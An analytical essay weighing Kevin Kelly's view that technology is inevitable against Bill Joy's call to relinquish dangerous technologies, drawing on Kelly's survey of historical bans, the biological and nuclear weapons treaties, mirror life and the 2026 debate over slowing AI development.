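Kelly knows he cannot prove the point without rerunning history. In a 2023 interview with the economics writer Noah Smith, *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist* (Noahpinion), he said that the modern technium is a sample of one and the prehistoric continents a sample of five, and that he would like a hundred alien civilisations to compare. The continents provide evidence mainly about tools that a small group could make and use on its own, and much less about technologies that need laboratories, investors and laws.

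### What Kelly means by "inevitable"

Kelly uses "inevitable" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a technology only has to exist once, and he thinks somebody will eventually build almost anything that can be built. In the stronger sense, it must also come into wide use, with a momentum beyond individual choice. His test case is the picture phone. An artist sketched one in 1878, the German post office demonstrated working models in 1938, and AT&T put commercial versions in New York phone booths after the 1964 World's Fair. AT&T cancelled the service, which had only about 500 subscribers at its peak. In 2010 Kelly was making video calls to his daughter in Shanghai, but noted that the habit was still uncommon. Video calling is now routine, which fits his view, but the long delay also shows how hard the view is to test, because a technology that has not caught on may just be late.

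Kelly calls the weaker sense trivial, and for jetpacks it is, since one jetpack in a garage changes very little. But it matters for the technologies Joy feared, because a single engineered virus could spread without anyone choosing to adopt it.

Kelly argues that a given kind of technology will arrive sooner or later, but that its date and character are not fixed. In his words, "Telephones were inevitable, but the iPhone wasn't." He sees three forces shaping what happens: the laws of physics together with the tendencies of complex systems, the influence of earlier inventions, and people's choices. He compares this to growing up, where everyone who lives long enough becomes a teenager but nobody has to become a delinquent.

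He also compares technology to water behind a dam. The water pushes constantly against the dam and will some day leak through, but the dam may hold it "for centuries". He says people can slow or postpone a technology, and points to North Korea, which is almost dark in night-time satellite photographs while its neighbours are brightly lit. He isn't entirely consistent, since he writes in an earlier chapter that for nearly everyone "the inevitable happens on schedule". The dam comparison is the more careful version, and it concedes a good deal to Joy, because holding back engineered plagues for two centuries would be a great success.

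Kelly's remarks on computer chips show how much timing can matter. He guesses that if communism had won the Cold War, chips would still have improved exponentially, but might have doubled in power only every five years. Over fifty years, that would be ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement. He says the actual improvement was 30-million-fold. His guess therefore implies that politics could have made computers about 30,000 times less powerful than they were.

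Kelly writes that "the character of each technology is up to us", and that a society can design its schools to favour equality or excellence, and its assembly lines to favour output or workers' skills. Some readers have wrongly taken him to mean that people have no choice. Cyborgology's *The Unabomber Was Only Half Right* (2012) gives his book's one clear suggestion as "leave technology alone", and Nye thought that anyone who believed Kelly would see little point in regulation. Kelly partly invites this misreading by also saying that the human mind may be the weakest influence on the technium, and that people should sometimes "surrender to its lead".

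### The Kaczynski passage

The passage by Kaczynski that had troubled Joy, about a society that can no longer turn off its machines, also struck Kelly. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because machines made better ones, until society was too complex for people to run. This would happen without people ever deciding to hand over power or machines seizing it.

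Joy took this as a warning and looked for technologies to give up before it was too late. Kelly discusses it in his book and in *The Unabomber Was Right*, an essay on his blog, The Technium, where he says he finds it "hard to argue against". He points out that autopilots already fly aircraft and algorithms control electrical grids, and that it would be difficult to switch off the internet if others wanted it on. He also agrees that technologies that begin as optional can become hard to refuse, as cars have.

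Kaczynski thought technology takes away freedom, but Kelly says new technology opens more options than it closes. He points out that billions of people have left mountain villages for cities because cities gave them more choices, even though they knew they would lose clean air and their families' support. In his cabin, Kaczynski could hoe potatoes at any hour but do little else, while Kelly could hear a lecture on number theory one day and be lost in Death Valley the next.

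This is a good answer to Kaczynski's complaint about modern life, but it doesn't answer the passage, which is about what a whole society can still stop. People may gain more choices every year and still collectively lose the power to turn the machines off. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection in *What Tech Wants* on Overcoming Bias. If everyone in an auditorium stands up to see better, they may all be worse off than if they had stayed seated. Hanson thought technology's gains had outweighed such harms so far, and expected Kelly to say the same.

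Kelly is also arguing against a much larger demand than Joy's. Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial civilisation, and Kelly replies that its gains outweigh "the alternative of no machine at all". Joy wanted to keep most machines, so this reply would count against Joy only if technology were so unified that nobody could remove a part of it. Kaczynski believed it was, and Kelly quotes him on this with apparent approval, but Kelly also says in the same essay that people can avoid particular technologies and that the Amish "do it well".

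### Society's influence and the direction of evolution

*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) was a reply to Joy, but its main objection applies to Kelly too. Brown and Duguid argued that prophets of technology suffer from tunnel vision, following one invention forward in a straight line and leaving out the courts, customers, governments and protesters who will change its course. Joy had written that there were "no brakes", and they replied that he was looking for them in the wrong place. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents of genetically engineered food thought its spread was unstoppable, but boycotts, lawsuits and new rules followed. StarLink, an engineered maize, earned its maker less than $1 million in licences and cost the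 company hundreds of millions after the maize got into other crops.

The nuclear example is a serious warning against trusting trend lines, as Kelly often does. The later history of engineered crops supports his argument better. Most American maize and soya is now genetically engineered, while farmers in the European Union grow very little engineered maize or soya. Society decided where the crops would grow but did not eliminate them. Brown and Duguid also misjudged computers. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language skills, but chatbots now converse fluently about most subjects.

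Kelly leaves room for society by counting collective choice as one of his three forces. But he also includes laws and institutions in the technium. By that definition, a treaty to relinquish nanotechnology would be part of the technium too, which makes it unclear what technology is supposed to be autonomous from. Nye called the idea of the technium so broad that it "can define nothing". That is too harsh, because Kelly's claims about inventions can be tested without the idea, but its breadth seriously weakens his claim that technology is autonomous.

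Reviewers also objected to Kelly's biology. He thinks that technology continues trends in evolution, and lists thirteen, including complexity, diversity, freedom, beauty and sentience. His best evidence is that evolution repeats itself. In his launch talk he said that eyes had evolved independently thirty times and flapping wings four times. Joseph Reagle, in a 2010 review also called *What Technology Wants*, described the technium as "teleonomic", meaning that it seeks a goal of its own, and complained that Kelly barely engaged with decades of earlier debate about determinism.

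Such repetition suggests that only a few designs work well, but it does not show that evolution aims at anything. Life began about as simple as it could be, so random change alone would eventually produce some complicated species. Most organisms are still single cells. Kelly replies that a newer group of biologists has made a convincing case for a trend towards complexity. He admits that nobody can say whether a Boeing 747 is more complex than a cucumber, which makes such a trend hard to measure.

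Nye asked why anyone should assume that the trends are good for people. He thought it just as plausible to say that technology wants to dominate or eliminate them. Kelly answers that every new technology adds a choice, and so tips the balance slightly towards good. In the launch talk he said that creating a tenth of a percent more than we destroy each year is enough, because the gain compounds. At that rate, doubling takes almost 700 years. Compounding also fails if a single loss wipes out everything, and Joy was worried about that kind of loss.

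### Kelly on the technium and AI since 2023

Kelly has kept the idea of the technium and now states it more strongly. In 2010 he spoke of a slight bit of autonomy, but in the 2023 interview with Noahpinion he called the technium "a persistent system with agency" whose tendencies are independent of humans. One of these tendencies is copying, which computers and networks do constantly in order to work. He therefore expects laws that try to prevent copying to fail, including those meant to keep art out of AI training. He still thinks people can steer technology through what they choose to use, regulation, and new inventions that fix the problems of old ones.

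Kelly told Noahpinion that AI would eventually change society more than fire or electricity had, but that the full effects would take centuries. He expected thousands of different AIs, still thought of them as "artificial aliens", and said that they would be partners, assistants and pets to people. He compared the chatbots of the day to interns, whose work someone has to check. He also said that AI had made no real progress in deductive reasoning. That is no longer true, since AI systems have since proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades.

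Kelly's most doubtful claim was that giving AIs ethical guidelines is not difficult because "it is just more code". Developers train a chatbot rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result can differ from what they intended. Kelly thought the hard part was agreeing on what the ethics should be. That is certainly hard, but agreement would not guarantee that the training worked.

Kelly has moved closer to Joy on one point. In 2010 he considered three futures for complex technology, and bet that most of it would stay simple. The third future, which he thought least likely, was that the most complex things people use in a day would be beyond any single person's understanding. When the writer Jeannette Cooperman asked him by email whether he would still make that bet, he replied that "we are moving towards #3" (*The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, 2023). That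 future is close to the condition in Kaczynski's passage, where people can no longer make the decisions that keep the system running.

Kelly is still an optimist. He was explaining the technium as recently as June 2025, in the WPSU television interview *Writer Kevin Kelly*. According to Every's *How to Predict the Future Like Kevin Kelly*, his project for that year was to imagine a world a hundred years ahead that he would want to live in, shaped by AI and genetic engineering, both of which Joy had listed as dangers.

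## Whether bans work, and Kelly's alternative

Kelly's case against relinquishment rests largely on history. In 2006 he searched for every large-scale ban on a technology in the previous thousand years and published the results in *The Futility of Prohibition* on his blog, The Technium. He counted official bans on specific technologies by nations, religious groups or whole cultures, but not bans by individuals or small localities. He found about 40 and concluded that "prohibitions are in effect postponements."

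### Forty bans in a thousand years

Some of these bans failed. In 1139 Pope Innocent II and the Second Lateran Council banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but they had no way to enforce the ban. In his book, Kelly quotes the historian David Bachrach, who found that such bans were "not at all effective" and that the crossbow remained the dominant hand-held missile weapon for the rest of the high Middle Ages. In 1299 Florence forbade its bankers to use Arabic numerals, while the rest of Italy eagerly adopted them.

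The longest bans are harder to dismiss. Kelly says that Ming China banned ships of exploration for three centuries. In the blog post he says Japan banned guns for one century, and in the book he says three. The shoguns restricted guns rather than banning them. They licensed gunmakers, and farmers kept shooting at animals that ate their crops. The restrictions lasted about two and a half centuries, until after American warships arrived in 1853. Kelly argues that technology changed slowly in those centuries, so a long ban then was like a short one now.

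Kelly also thinks it significant that there were only 40 bans. But a short list shows that societies seldom ban technologies, not that bans fail. The list also mixes vaccines, copy machines and bathtubs with nuclear bombs. (Bathtubs may not belong there, since the best-known story of American cities restricting them comes from a hoax that the journalist H. L. Mencken published in 1917.) People give up a ban on something useful much sooner than they would give up one on engineered plagues.

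Kelly's most striking evidence is a chart that plots the length of each ban against the year it began. The bans get steadily shorter, which he attributes to faster technological change. But the chart includes only bans that had ended, so a ban that began in 1906 could appear in 2006 only if it had lasted 100 years or less.

This alone could produce the pattern. Suppose that in every period bans last anywhere from 0 to 200 years, with every length equally likely. A survey in 2006 would then find:

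| Ban began | Longest ban that could have ended | Average of bans that ended | Share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1506 | 200 years | 100 years | none |
| 1906 | 100 years | 50 years | half |
| 1966 | 40 years | 20 years | four fifths |

The average length falls from 100 years to 20 even though nothing about bans has changed. Kelly may still be right that bans are getting shorter, but to show it he would have to count the bans still in force.

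The chart also leaves out every ban that is still working. Kelly mentions Freon, a cheap coolant that damaged the ozone layer, but not the 1987 treaty under which governments have ended nearly all production of such chemicals. He calls the cut in nuclear weapons the only worldwide relinquishment that seems to be working. The Freon phaseout is another, though it was easier because manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

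### Biological and nuclear weapons

Joy's precedent was President Nixon's decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons for the United States. In 1972 governments signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and only in 1992 did President Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible.

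This badly weakens the precedent and fits Kelly's warning that prohibition drives technologies underground, "where their worst traits are emphasized." But the convention had no inspectors, whereas Joy wanted inspection on a very large scale. The American renunciation has held for more than fifty years, and no state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since the convention came into force. The ban was still better than an open race between the two superpowers, even though one of them broke it in secret.

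Kelly counted 65,000 nuclear weapons at the peak in 1986 and 20,000 when he wrote. In 2026 there are about 12,000, more than four fifths below the peak. The trend is less encouraging, because the decline comes from dismantling old warheads while several countries are adding new ones, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

The philosopher Max More, who attacked Joy's essay within weeks, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that the world had failed to stop nuclear technology from spreading, even though it is terrifying and fairly easy to detect. It has spread, but much less than people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but in 2026 nine have it. This limited spread is not relinquishment in Joy's full sense, because nobody has given up the knowledge.

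### Mirror life

A closer match to Joy's proposal appeared in December 2024. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that thirty-eight scientists warned that month of the dangers of mirror organisms, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can have a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and many of the viruses that kill bacteria recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might be unable to stop a mirror bacterium. The scientists asked that nobody try to make one unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

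In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, written for the research organisation RAND, Glickstein (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make mirror life in ten to thirty years. If the warning is right, a mirror bacterium would be much closer to gray goo than anything nanotechnology has produced, because it would copy itself and have few natural enemies.

Kelly argues that it is almost impossible to foresee a technology's harms before it exists. Mirror life is a good counterexample, since scientists inferred its danger from well-understood biochemistry. They could be wrong about how well a mirror bacterium would grow, but nobody can safely find out by releasing one.

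It is also an unusually easy case. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea, and hardly anybody stands to profit from it. Even so, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) found that preventing it was proving harder than one might expect. Mirror-image molecules could lead to better medicines, so scientists want to keep making them, but they have to decide how far towards a whole cell the research may go. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

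### Slowing AI

Restraint is much harder when the technology already makes money. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI.

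The companies' own proposal was milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea within nine hours.

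Six days later, four people who paid for the companies' chatbots sued. They alleged that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down by itself, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). But senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If the plaintiffs are right, companies can legally slow down only on their own, which competition discourages. Joy complained in 2000 that there were no brakes, but he did not consider that firms might break the law by agreeing to slow down. The government could exempt them, but Senator Josh Hawley said there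 was "no world" in which he would agree to that, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also hoped for agreements with China and ranked them by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible, followed by shared testing before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because satellites can't track how fast a model is improving the way they can count missile silos.

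So far the companies have given up little. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, noted that Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver has to stop the car. Fourteen days is too short for much new safety research, though it may be enough to find a serious fault that testers missed.

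### Kelly's case against precaution

Kelly rejects the Precautionary Principle as well as bans. In its strong form, the principle requires people to show that a technology is safe before anyone uses it. Kelly objects mainly because a technology's worst effects often appear only when it is common. Early critics of the car worried that engines would explode or brakes would fail. Smog, traffic jams and suburban sprawl appeared only when there were hundreds of thousands of cars, so no test of a single car could have revealed them.

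He adds that every useful technology does some harm, so a strict precautionary rule would permit none. It also doesn't account for the risks of whatever people use instead. He says that most substitutes for asbestos are at least as toxic, and that removing asbestos from a building can be more dangerous than leaving it there.

These are good objections to the strong form of the principle. Kelly says that all versions require proof of safety, but the 1992 Rio Declaration does not. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. When Kelly quotes the declaration, he leaves out its opening condition, which limits the rule to "threats of serious or irreversible damage." Joy was worried about such threats, and the weaker rule is a reasonable response to them.

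Kelly's fullest example is the insecticide DDT. In the 1950s health workers sprayed it inside houses and, by his account, reduced malaria by 70 percent. Farmers then sprayed it by the ton on cotton, it got into rivers and wildlife, and the United States banned it in 1972. Malaria returned in Asia and Africa, and aid agencies refused to pay for household spraying. Kelly wants to give DDT a "better job" by using it in houses instead of on crops.

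This is good advice, but governments had already taken it. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 explicitly lets countries use DDT against malaria, though Kelly says that 91 countries and the European Union signed it in 1991 to phase out DDT altogether. He also leaves out that heavy spraying on farms had bred mosquitoes that DDT no longer killed, so the ban on crop spraying may have helped to keep it useful in houses. Governments redirected DDT by banning one of its uses, whereas Kelly presents redirection as the alternative to prohibition.

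### From More's reply to the five proactions

Kelly took his alternative from More. In his reply of May 2000, More called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. Like Postrel, he thought people would never all agree to it, and that a partial version would disarm responsible people while leaving dangerous abilities to others. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy had made relinquishment look like a good bet by exaggerating its chance of success and ignoring its harms, including the deaths of people whom the new medicine might have saved. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and to work on defences.

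In 2004 More turned this attitude into a rule, the Proactionary Principle, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. Kelly reduced More's guidelines to five "proactions":

1. Anticipate good and bad effects by every available means, including science fiction, without treating forecasts as verdicts.
2. Assess the technology continually for as long as anyone uses it.
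3. Rank the risks, put proven ones ahead of hypothetical ones, and treat natural risks the same way as technological ones.
4. Correct harm quickly and compensate the victims.
5. Redirect a harmful technology to a better use instead of banning it.

The fourth proaction assumes that people can correct the harm. Kelly suggests treating unintended consequences, "even fatal ones", like bugs in software. More's first version of his principle, in *The Proactionary Principle*, allowed restrictions where a harm was both severe and reasonably likely, and gave irreversible harms priority over passing ones. Kelly's five proactions leave out both provisions, the parts of More's principle that could justify stopping an engineered plague. But More also preferred to act on certain and immediate threats, so his principle would not clearly have supported Joy in 2000.

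Kelly's favourite example of good assessment also includes bans. The Amish discuss a new technology, let a few families try it, and watch how it affects them and their neighbours. If the elders dislike the result, they can ban the technology. This is a sensible way to judge solar panels or telephones, but it works only because the elders can still remove them after the trial.

### Kelly's answer to Joy

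Kelly answers Joy by name near the end of the same chapter. He says Joy asked scientists to relinquish the genetic, robotic, information and nano technologies that someone could turn into weapons. This description leaves out Joy's fears of accidents and of robots replacing people. Kelly then mentions several other proposed bans and writes, "This is exactly the wrong thing to do." He considers the technologies inevitable and wants people to try them immediately, in what he calls a "try-atorium" instead of a moratorium. He thinks high-risk technologies need more investment and more chances, much as a difficult child needs more attention.

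Kelly's example is the self-driving car. He says human drivers kill millions of people a year (the World Health Organization's figure is about 1.2 million), so robot cars that killed half a million would be an improvement. The argument works for cars because each crash kills only a few people and engineers can learn from it.

Kelly's alternative works much less well for things that copy themselves, and he comes close to admitting this. He calls self-duplicating technologies "our scariest offspring" and says that no others will test people's ability to steer technology as much. He writes that the speed of their copying "complicates our ability to proactively engage and test." Security experts told him that none of the thousands of kinds of computer viruses and worms had gone extinct. He considers gray goo unlikely but expects a few fragile kinds of nanomachines to breed in the wild, and says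 that people may never get rid of them.

In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) contrast people who would act and fix problems along the way with people who would resolve them beforehand. Kelly's alternative takes the first approach, and its main weakness is that it requires mistakes people can survive. If each of 100 trials carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Giving a high-risk technology more chances lowers the odds of avoiding disaster unless each trial also makes the next one safer.

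Kelly's best answer is that if a technology will come anyway, a ban only delays the mistakes, which someone will then make in secret, with a more powerful version and with nobody prepared. People who start early can learn while the technology is still weak. This argument is strong when applied to AI, where developers can study the faults of today's models before they build more powerful ones, but weak when applied to a contagious virus or a mirror bacterium, because the first one to escape could cause a catastrophe.

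### Narrower limits and the value of delay

In *Promise and Peril*, his October reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) took a position between Joy's and Kelly's. He thought that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would be economic suicide and would leave it to terrorists. But he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up only the most dangerous designs. His examples included a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment, and a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. He said that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad relinquishment should be.

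More also accepted voluntary limits of this kind where a safer method was available. The call to keep mirror molecules but not make mirror bacteria is a good example. Such limits are easier to defend than Joy's broad proposal, because they require giving up much less and people can agree on them without deciding what humanity wants. They do little to stop someone who intends harm, so Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and technical defences.

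He took some comfort from computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but he estimated that antivirus software had kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He added that people would respond far more intensely to a replicator that could kill. They probably would, but defences against computer viruses improved through thousands of attacks that people could recover from, and people might not get as much practice against a lethal replicator.

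Kelly concludes that bans postpone technologies, which could be enough for Joy if defences improve in the meantime. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 2030 and a good defence in 2050, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each year between them. The total risk is about 18 percent. A ban that delays the technology until 2045 reduces it to about 5 percent. If the ban also delays the defence by ten years, the risk is about 14 percent, and if it delays the defence by fifteen, the risk is about 18 percent again.

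A delay is therefore most useful where people can build the defence without the dangerous technology. Disease is the best case, because people can improve ventilation, masks and early detection without designing a dangerous pathogen. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence now, before AI makes biological weapons much easier to produce. Nanotechnology is a worse case if More is right that only people with the most advanced knowledge could defend themselves. AI falls between the two, since researchers can learn a lot from existing models but may need stronger models to learn how those fail. Amodei also thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

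If attackers always keep the advantage, as Joy believed in 2000, no delay would be long enough. He would need permanent bans, and Kelly's history, though flawed, gives little reason to expect bans to last. But Joy's later investments in vaccines and rapid tests suggest he came to think that delay was worthwhile if it gave people time to develop defences against disease.
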